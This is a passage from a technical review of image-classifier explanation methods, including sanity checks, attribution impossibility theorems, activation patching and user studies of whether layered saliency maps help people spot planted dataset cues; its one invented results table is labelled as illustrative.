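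A third result is harder to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) uses masks to explain how close two images are in a network's internal representation. When the test shuffled the layers cumulatively from the top, the correlation with the original map stayed between −0.24 and 0.28. When it shuffled only the fourth of eight layers, the correlation was 0.92. Either the method failed to detect a real change, or that layer had little influence on the result and the map should have stayed the same.

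*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives reasons to take the second possibility seriously. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should stay irrelevant whatever happens above them. In a ResNet, some connections bypass the random layer, and the logits of a ResNet-34 remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The paper also proves that a common similarity measure favours noisy maps, so a map of random dots can get an excellent score on the check.

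They found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the check, beat Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods when they hid parts of the image. This agrees with Guided Backpropagation's strong exclusion results in xAiTrees, though both findings come from the same general kind of test.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made images for which they knew which object a correct map should highlight. One task joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from the espresso's group determined the label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one. They also added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. The two networks' maps differed,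 each highlighting the object that network had to name. Guided Backpropagation can therefore depend on the network when an image contains both relevant and irrelevant objects. But these were example maps, not a measured success rate, and knowing which object is relevant doesn't reveal the order in which the network computes its answer.

Rodrigues and colleagues didn't include a randomised network in the main experiments of their 2024 version. Such a check would need some care, because a tree built from visible edges gives a trained network and a random one the same tidy regions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, notes that the check can work for any type of explanation, given a suitable similarity measure. For a layered explanation, a researcher could compare how the two networks rank the regions.

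If the trained and random networks ranked the regions very differently, that would be good evidence that the order depends on what the trained network learned. The ranking would still show only how the regions scored, not the order in which the network considered them, and a viewer could make up an equally convincing story about what the random network considered first.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

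Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular methods can't be relied on to beat random guessing at certain questions about a model. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as ruling out any attribution method that meets a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem is narrower than that. It covers methods with both of these properties:

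- A complete method gives attributions that add up to the model's output for the example minus its average output over a baseline, such as a black picture or the training images.
- A linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value, and is choosing between two answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls".

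The theorem assumes that the feature's possible values include an interval that extends beyond this neighbourhood on both sides, and that the baseline gives some probability to the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for each candidate answer, every model that behaves as that answer describes inside the neighbourhood and is continuous and made of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can meet this condition.

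Under these assumptions, any rule that chooses between the two answers using only the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first answer when the second is true. Each is the worst-case value over the models in question. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

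Two models with a single feature $x$ show how this can happen. Let the feature's value be 1 and its baseline be 0. Model A outputs $2x$. Model B's output rises with a slope of 4 until $x$ is 0.75, then falls with a slope of −4. Both models output 0 at $x = 0$ and 2 at $x = 1$, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 2 in each. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

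Because the theorem is about worst cases, a method could still do well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also did so on images, but the image experiments tested single pixels. They are weaker evidence about regions, which are much more likely to have a measurable effect.

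The theorem doesn't cover occlusion scores because they aren't complete. For the two tap classifiers, they add up to 3 and 15, although hiding everything lowers the output by 9 in both. The theorem applies to Integrated Gradients, but xAiTrees uses that method only to draw borders. The theorem is a more direct problem for anyone who uses ShapBPT's Owen values to predict the effect of small changes, because those values have both properties when each region counts as one feature.

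Occlusion avoids the problem by measuring only what happens when a particular fill replaces the dish. It does not show what would happen if the dish became slightly brighter. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times to answer it.

Another theorem does apply to occlusion rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. It holds for any type of model, as long as equally good models can differ in which features matter more.

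Suppose sinks and dishes nearly always appear together in the training photographs. One network might rely more on sinks, and another, just as accurate, more on dishes. Any fixed ranking of the two objects would be wrong for one of these networks, so a faithful ranking may have to change when the network is retrained. Declaring a tie avoids this problem but leaves the objects unordered. A layered explanation can still rank the regions correctly for one fixed network, but a ranking such as "sink, then dish" may not describe the next network trained on the same photographs.

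### Why methods rank the same regions differently

The two tap classifiers also show how methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. The table compares three ways to score a region.

| Classifier | Region | Drop when hidden | Output when shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap is enough | Each tap | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| One tap is enough | Dish | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both taps are needed | Each tap | 6 | 0 | 3 |
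| Both taps are needed | Dish | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When one tap is enough, hiding ranks the dish first, showing ranks the taps first, and the Shapley values of all three regions are equal. When both taps are needed, hiding ranks the taps first and showing ranks the dish first. The Shapley values don't change, so they can't distinguish a classifier that needs only one tap from one that needs both.

Explanations also often disagree in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreement to the non-linearity of networks and to the methods' different assumptions, including those about how to alter the data.

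They tried to settle the disagreement by combining ten methods, including occlusion, to find the 20 most influential patches in each image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the best single method scored 0.34 on a measure of fidelity where lower is better, and averaging all ten scored 0.37. Voting scored 0.30 to 0.32 when they kept only methods whose rankings fitted the voting rule's statistical assumptions. Combining methods can therefore help, but a vote between hiding and showing would still mix the answers to two different questions about the taps.

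Two methods that rank the same regions in opposite orders can both be right as measurements of the network's inputs and outputs, but not as records of the network's steps.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that many heatmaps in the Grad-CAM family highlight nearly the same pixels for a network's top two predicted classes. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to occlusion trees, because occlusion scores are specific to one class. The dish, for example, can score highly for "dishwasher" and near zero for "cat".

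### What a claim about the computation would need

The strength of occlusion is that the program changes the picture and runs the network on the result. If hiding the dish with a grey fill lowers the "dishwasher" logit by 3, that is a measurement of one network's response to one photograph. It doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside the network, and it may be all an engineer needs to decide which photographs to collect next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction, placing saliency maps, LIME and SHAP among methods that explain "input-output sensitivity" and leave the internal mechanism open.

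To study the mechanism, researchers have to measure and change what happens inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that are easy to confuse. If a program can detect a sink from the activations of layer 7 (the numbers that layer produces), then the layer represents the sink, but the network may not use that information. If changing those activations changes the label, then the label depends on them, but their role in the computation is still unknown. Finding out how several components depend on one another takes further experiments.

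Activation patching could give "sink before dish" a testable meaning. A researcher hides the dish and runs the network, but at one layer replaces the activations at the dish's position with those from the intact photograph, then does the same for the sink.

| Layer restored | Logit with the dish hidden | Logit with the sink hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 |

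At layer 3, restoring either object's position brings back the full logit, so the relevant evidence is still at that position. At layer 7, this works for the dish but not for the sink, because the sink's evidence has already spread to other positions, which still reflect the image with the sink hidden. In this network, the sink's evidence therefore combined with its surroundings at an earlier layer than the dish's did.

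The result would need controls before anyone relied on it. Evidence from a small region can spread beyond its borders sooner just because the region is small, so the researcher should compare other patches of the same sizes. Hu and colleagues also note that activation patching results can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the effect, so the choice of fill still matters.

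Backups inside a network cause the same difficulty as the two taps. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which later components partly made up for the loss when researchers disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate positions to one another. A small effect from disabling a component therefore doesn't prove that the component was unused.

They give an example from neuroscience where a joint test resolved the question. In mice preparing a movement, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts what the animal will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The comparison showed that each side could restore the other. Hiding both taps similarly reveals what hiding only one does not.

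Work of this kind exists for image models too. *EXP-CAM* (2025) combines a search for minimal image explanations with a search for circuits, which are small subnetworks that each carry out a particular computation. It cites a 2024 study by Rajaram and colleagues, who extracted subnetworks that recognise concepts in vision models and changed the models' predictions by editing those subnetworks. For the dishwasher photograph, a layered explanation could be used to start such a search at the components that respond to the sink and the dish.

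## Do layered explanations help people find a model's faults?

An explanation can only help to fix a network if somebody notices from it that the network is relying on the wrong thing. In the 2024 version of their paper, Rodrigues and colleagues tested this with 34 volunteers and three networks that they had tried to make faulty on purpose. Overall, more volunteers found the planted faults with one configuration of xAiTrees than with any other method. But the volunteers saw only one level for each photograph, so the study doesn't test whether a series of levels helps.

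### Three networks with planted cues

The researchers trained three ResNet18 networks on small collections of cat and dog images in which one class always appeared with a particular cue. In the first collection every cat sat on a cushion, in the second every dog was next to a grid, and in the third every cat was with a human.

For each method and network, the volunteers saw five correctly classified photographs from the skewed class, with their explanations in a second row. They had to say what the explanations highlighted. Rodrigues and colleagues counted an answer as "detection" if it named either the planted cue or the background in general, and as "identification" only if it named the cue. The other answers were the animal, or that the volunteer couldn't tell.

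The table covers seven of the ten methods and gives the percentage of volunteers who detected the cue, followed by the percentage who identified it. ACE looks for visual concepts that matter to a class, and the researchers drew its top five concepts on the same photographs. All three xAiTrees configurations use the watershed by area. CaOC is the score based on changes in rank.

| Method | Cushions | Grids | Humans |
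|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 14.7 / 11.8 |
| LIME | 14.7 / 5.9 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 50.0 / 35.3 |
| Ms-IV | 29.4 / 14.7 | 23.5 / 17.6 | 29.4 / 17.6 |
| ACE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 61.7 / 44.1 | 11.8 / 5.9 |
| Tree-Occ (visible edges, plain occlusion) | 20.5 / 2.9 | 57.6 / 39.4 | 42.4 / 12.1 |
| Tree-CaOC (visible edges, CaOC) | 46.9 / 18.8 | 59.4 / 46.9 | 57.6 / 36.4 |
| IG-Tree-CaOC (Integrated Gradients, CaOC) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 29.4 / 26.5 | 57.6 / 39.4 |

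In Rodrigues and colleagues' table, more volunteers detected the grids with ACE than with Tree-CaOC. For the humans, IG-Tree-CaOC tied with Tree-CaOC on detection and did slightly better on identification. They nevertheless write that Tree-CaOC had the highest results for all three networks on both measures.

The margins are also small when counted in people, with Tree-CaOC never more than one person ahead of the next-best method on identification. The percentages are consistent with 32 to 34 answers to each question, so Tree-CaOC's 18.8% for cushions means 6 people identified the cue, against 5 with Ms-IV. For grids, 15 people identified the cue with Tree-CaOC and 15 with ACE. When the cue was humans, 12 people identified it with Tree-CaOC, 12 with LIME and 13 with IG-Tree-CaOC.

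Tree-CaOC stands out because it did reasonably well on all three networks. In total, volunteers named the right cue about 33 times with Tree-CaOC and 22 times with IG-Tree-CaOC, the runner-up. Even with Tree-CaOC, though, volunteers failed to name the cue in about two thirds of their answers.

The results are too uneven to support the explanation by Rodrigues and colleagues, which attributes the good results to methods that draw on more than one image, such as Ms-IV, ACE and the two CaOC configurations. ACE and IG-Tree-CaOC both scored zero on cushions, and LIME, which uses one image at a time, easily beat Ms-IV and ACE on humans. On grids, Tree-Occ came within two points of Tree-CaOC on detection, so most of the success probably came from something the two share, such as regions that follow visible edges.

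These percentages come from the 2024 version. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Rodrigues and colleagues still say that multiscale explanations "help identify biases", but they give no supporting figures there.

### Was "the animal" a wrong answer?

The study treats "animal" as a mistake, which is fair only if the networks had learned the planted cues. There is good reason to doubt that two of the three networks did. Rodrigues and colleagues also tested each network on 5,109 ordinary photographs without the skew.

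| Planted cue | Training photographs | Accuracy on the normal class | Accuracy on the skewed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 138 dogs, 69 cats | 86.9% | 84.8% |
| Dogs with grids | 85 cats, 56 dogs | 98.0% | 37.8% |
| Cats with humans | 161 dogs, 46 cats | 86.3% | 81.0% |

The first network correctly classified 85% of the cats in ordinary photographs, almost the same as its result for dogs. If it had recognised cats only by their cushions, it would have called most of them dogs. This result isn't very surprising, because all three networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of cat and dog. They already had good ways to tell the animals apart before they were trained on the pictures with cushions.

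Only the grid network looks clearly faulty, since it failed to recognise most ordinary dogs. But a general tendency to answer "cat" could produce the same numbers. Unequal numbers of training photographs are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the third collection was much more unbalanced and the network trained on it still recognised 81% of cats.

The cushion network may have used cushions as extra evidence whenever they were present, so its high accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that it ignored them. Removing the cushions from the five photographs and running the network again would have shown how much they contributed. Without that check, nobody knows the right answer to the question the volunteers were asked.

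The scores depend heavily on what the network was actually relying on. With Grad-CAM, 33 of 34 volunteers said that the cushion network's explanations highlighted the animal, and the study counts this as a complete failure. If the network was mainly relying on cats, Grad-CAM was the most accurate method and Tree-CaOC misled almost half of the volunteers. Tree-CaOC and IG-Tree-CaOC, both configurations of xAiTrees, also produced conflicting results. With IG-Tree-CaOC, 88% of volunteers answered "animal" and nobody detected the cushion.

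The grid network is the fairest test, and xAiTrees does well on it. With Tree-CaOC, 19 of 32 volunteers detected the cue, compared with 2 of 34 with LIME and none with Grad-CAM. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. A grid also suits the method because, like a fence, it can form a single region.

A volunteer may also have said "grid" simply because every dog in the row had one next to it. Showing the same photographs with explanations of a sound network would test this. If 59% of volunteers reported the grid for the faulty network and 55% reported it for the sound one, the explanations would be almost useless for telling the two apart. The detection task didn't include a network known to be sound, so the study can't measure false alarms.

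Repetition is another problem. The form showed the same fifteen photographs for each method, one method at a time. By the later methods, a volunteer had seen the cats and their cushions many times and might have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Unless the order varied between volunteers, some methods had an advantage from their place in the form.

### Cues that nobody has planted

Finding a fault in a real network is harder than the volunteers' task. The volunteers weren't told what the cue was, but they were shown five photographs that shared it and asked for the important parts that the photographs had in common. An engineer who doesn't know about the cushions has no reason to compare five photographs of cats on cushions.

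The planted cues were also ordinary objects with names. Suppose instead that all the cat photographs came from one camera that gives pictures a slightly yellow tint. The tint covers the whole image, so hiding any one region leaves it everywhere else, and every region may score low for it. A layered explanation would still narrow to some region, perhaps the cat's face, and the engineer would probably conclude that the network was fine.

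*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023) reviews several earlier studies with people, which had mixed results. Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that people classified images no better with attribution maps than without them, apparently regardless of whether the maps selected relevant or irrelevant areas. Colin and colleagues (2022) found that maps helped people detect a network's biases and infer its visual strategies, but did not help them understand its failure cases.

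That last result raises a doubt about xAiTrees. Rodrigues and colleagues present their layered pictures mainly as a way to explain failures, such as the cat labelled "dishwasher", but their user study covers only correctly classified photographs. Even if the study's results on bias hold up, they may not apply to misclassified images.

### Which explanation do people like best?

In the second part of the form, the volunteers chose their preferred explanation for each of four photographs. The networks in this part had no planted cue. For the first two photographs, over 70% chose Tree-Occ or Tree-CaOC. For the third, Integrated Gradients came first with 26.5%, ahead of Tree-Occ and plain Occlusion with 20.6% each. For the fourth, 60.6% chose Grad-CAM and 18.2% chose Tree-CaOC.

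Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that people prefer to see the whole cat or dog highlighted, rather than small parts of it. That seems right, but the question encouraged this preference by asking which picture better showed "representative parts of the animal". Someone who follows that instruction will mark down an explanation that highlights a cushion, even if the network relies on cushions. A preference for whole animals therefore measures how plausible an explanation looks, and when the network is faulty, it favours the explanation that hides the fault. Grad-CAM's results on the grid network show that a plausible explanation can fail to reveal a fault, since all the volunteers saw the animal in its maps and nobody found the cue.

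Rashid and colleagues ran a similar study of ShapBPT with 20 participants. For each of four ImageNet photographs, participants ranked four explanations by how helpful they were for understanding the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). The comparison between ShapBPT and the rectangles is the most useful, because both methods divide credit by the same rule but cut up the image differently. People clearly prefer regions that follow the outlines of objects. Opinions on Grad-CAM were more divided. It came first three times as often as LIME but had nearly the same average rank, so participants who didn't put it first tended to put it near the bottom.

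Rashid and colleagues conclude that people find ShapBPT's explanations the most useful. But the participants only reported how useful the explanations seemed. They weren't given a task that required using them, so their answers couldn't be scored as right or wrong.

### People and a network looking at the same 5%

The experiments in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* gave people a task with right and wrong answers. The researchers took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and covered all but 5% of each in black. They chose the visible 5% in four ways: from other people's eye movements, areas other people had outlined, Grad-CAM explanations of a ResNet-152, and XRAI explanations of the same network. Participants read a label such as "desert", saw the visible 5% of a photograph, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

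In the first experiment, participants could often answer by elimination. Someone who sees a dark square may not recognise it as a computer monitor, but can tell that it isn't part of a desert. The second experiment, with 24 new participants, therefore took each wrong label from the most similar class, so an office might be labelled "dining room". The table gives the percentage of errors in the second experiment; guessing would produce about 50%.

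| Source of the visible 5% | Objects (lighthouse, windmill) | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 |
| Drawings | 4.2 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| XRAI | 7.5 | 16.2 | 19.4 |

Which explanation method is better depends on the kind of image. On objects, Grad-CAM caused twice as many errors as XRAI, partly because it often picked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top. On indoor scenes, XRAI caused more errors. It picked things like chair seats and table legs, whereas Grad-CAM tended to pick the dishes on a dining table, which show what room it is. A user study with only cats and dogs can't detect a reversal like this, so the xAiTrees results may not hold for kitchens or landscapes.

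Thirty-two of the participants also rated how well each piece showed its class, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings followed the same pattern, with XRAI higher for objects (8.6 to Grad-CAM's 6.7) and Grad-CAM higher for indoor scenes (7.2 to XRAI's 4.5). Asking people for their opinion therefore has some value for testing whether they can recognise what a region shows, but these ratings don't establish that people can judge whether the network used it.

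The researchers then gave the same pieces to the ResNet. Its results largely matched the participants' on when the Grad-CAM and XRAI selections were easy to classify, but not on the pieces that people had chosen. This is encouraging for the two methods because it suggests that the network can often classify regions that make sense to a person. But all the photographs came from ordinary classes. A network with the cushion fault should give different results from people, because it would classify 5% of the image as "cat" where a person sees only fabric.

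A related result makes it harder to treat such agreement as evidence of faithfulness. According to the paper's review, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that maps of human eye movements scored higher than four explanation methods on a test of fidelity to a network, even though the people they tracked weren't explaining the network. On easy photographs, most networks probably use the object itself, so a map can score well by always highlighting the object. Such a map would fail on faulty networks, where an explanation is most needed.

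The experiments also suggest how several levels might help. Showing only 5% of the image is similar to using a very selective level, and some of the XRAI pieces were hard to recognise because nothing around them was visible. A less selective level would also show the desk around the monitor. But showing the original photograph next to the explanation provides the same context, so the levels would need to offer something more to be an improvement.

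### Testing several levels against one

A direct test would need pairs of networks, one that relies on a planted cue and one that doesn't. The researcher would confirm the difference before recruiting anyone, by editing the cue in and out of photographs and recording how often the label changes. Each volunteer would then judge any given network only once and see one of these displays:

- the photographs alone
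- the photographs and one level, chosen at random from four
- the photographs and all four levels
- the photographs and a single picture in which each region's colour shows the last level it reaches
- the photographs and four nested levels with the regions in random order

If the single level were always the most selective one, rather than chosen at random, the full series could do better just because that level was a poor choice. The coloured picture is included because the levels nest, which lets one picture hold the same information as all four. If it works as well as the series, people benefit from knowing the ranking and don't need to see the levels in sequence.

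The researcher could ask the volunteers to predict the network's label for new pictures, such as an empty cushion or the same cat on a bare floor, instead of asking what the highlighted parts are. Running the network on those pictures would show whether the predictions were right, even if the network was faulty. The volunteers would also say whether they thought the network was faulty. The results might look like this invented example.

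| Display | Faulty networks called faulty | Sound networks called faulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| One level | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Four levels | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| One coloured picture | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Four levels in random order | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

If the researcher tested only faulty networks, as the xAiTrees study tried to do, four levels would appear to beat one by 15 points. The second column shows that four levels also increase false alarms by 15 points, so people are no better at telling faulty networks from sound ones. This could easily happen in practice, because every extra level is another chance for the explanation to show a cushion without the cat, and a volunteer looking for something suspicious will notice it.

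Thirty-four volunteers would be too few. A researcher needs about 170 people for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65%, if each person gives one answer. Fewer people would be enough if each person judged several networks.

The same experiment could test whether the four levels give people a false idea of how the network works. After people make their predictions, the researcher could ask which region the network used first, with "the pictures don't show this" as one of the answers. If people who saw the four levels name a region more often than people who saw the coloured picture, the levels are misleading them, and may do so even when they help people find the cushion.
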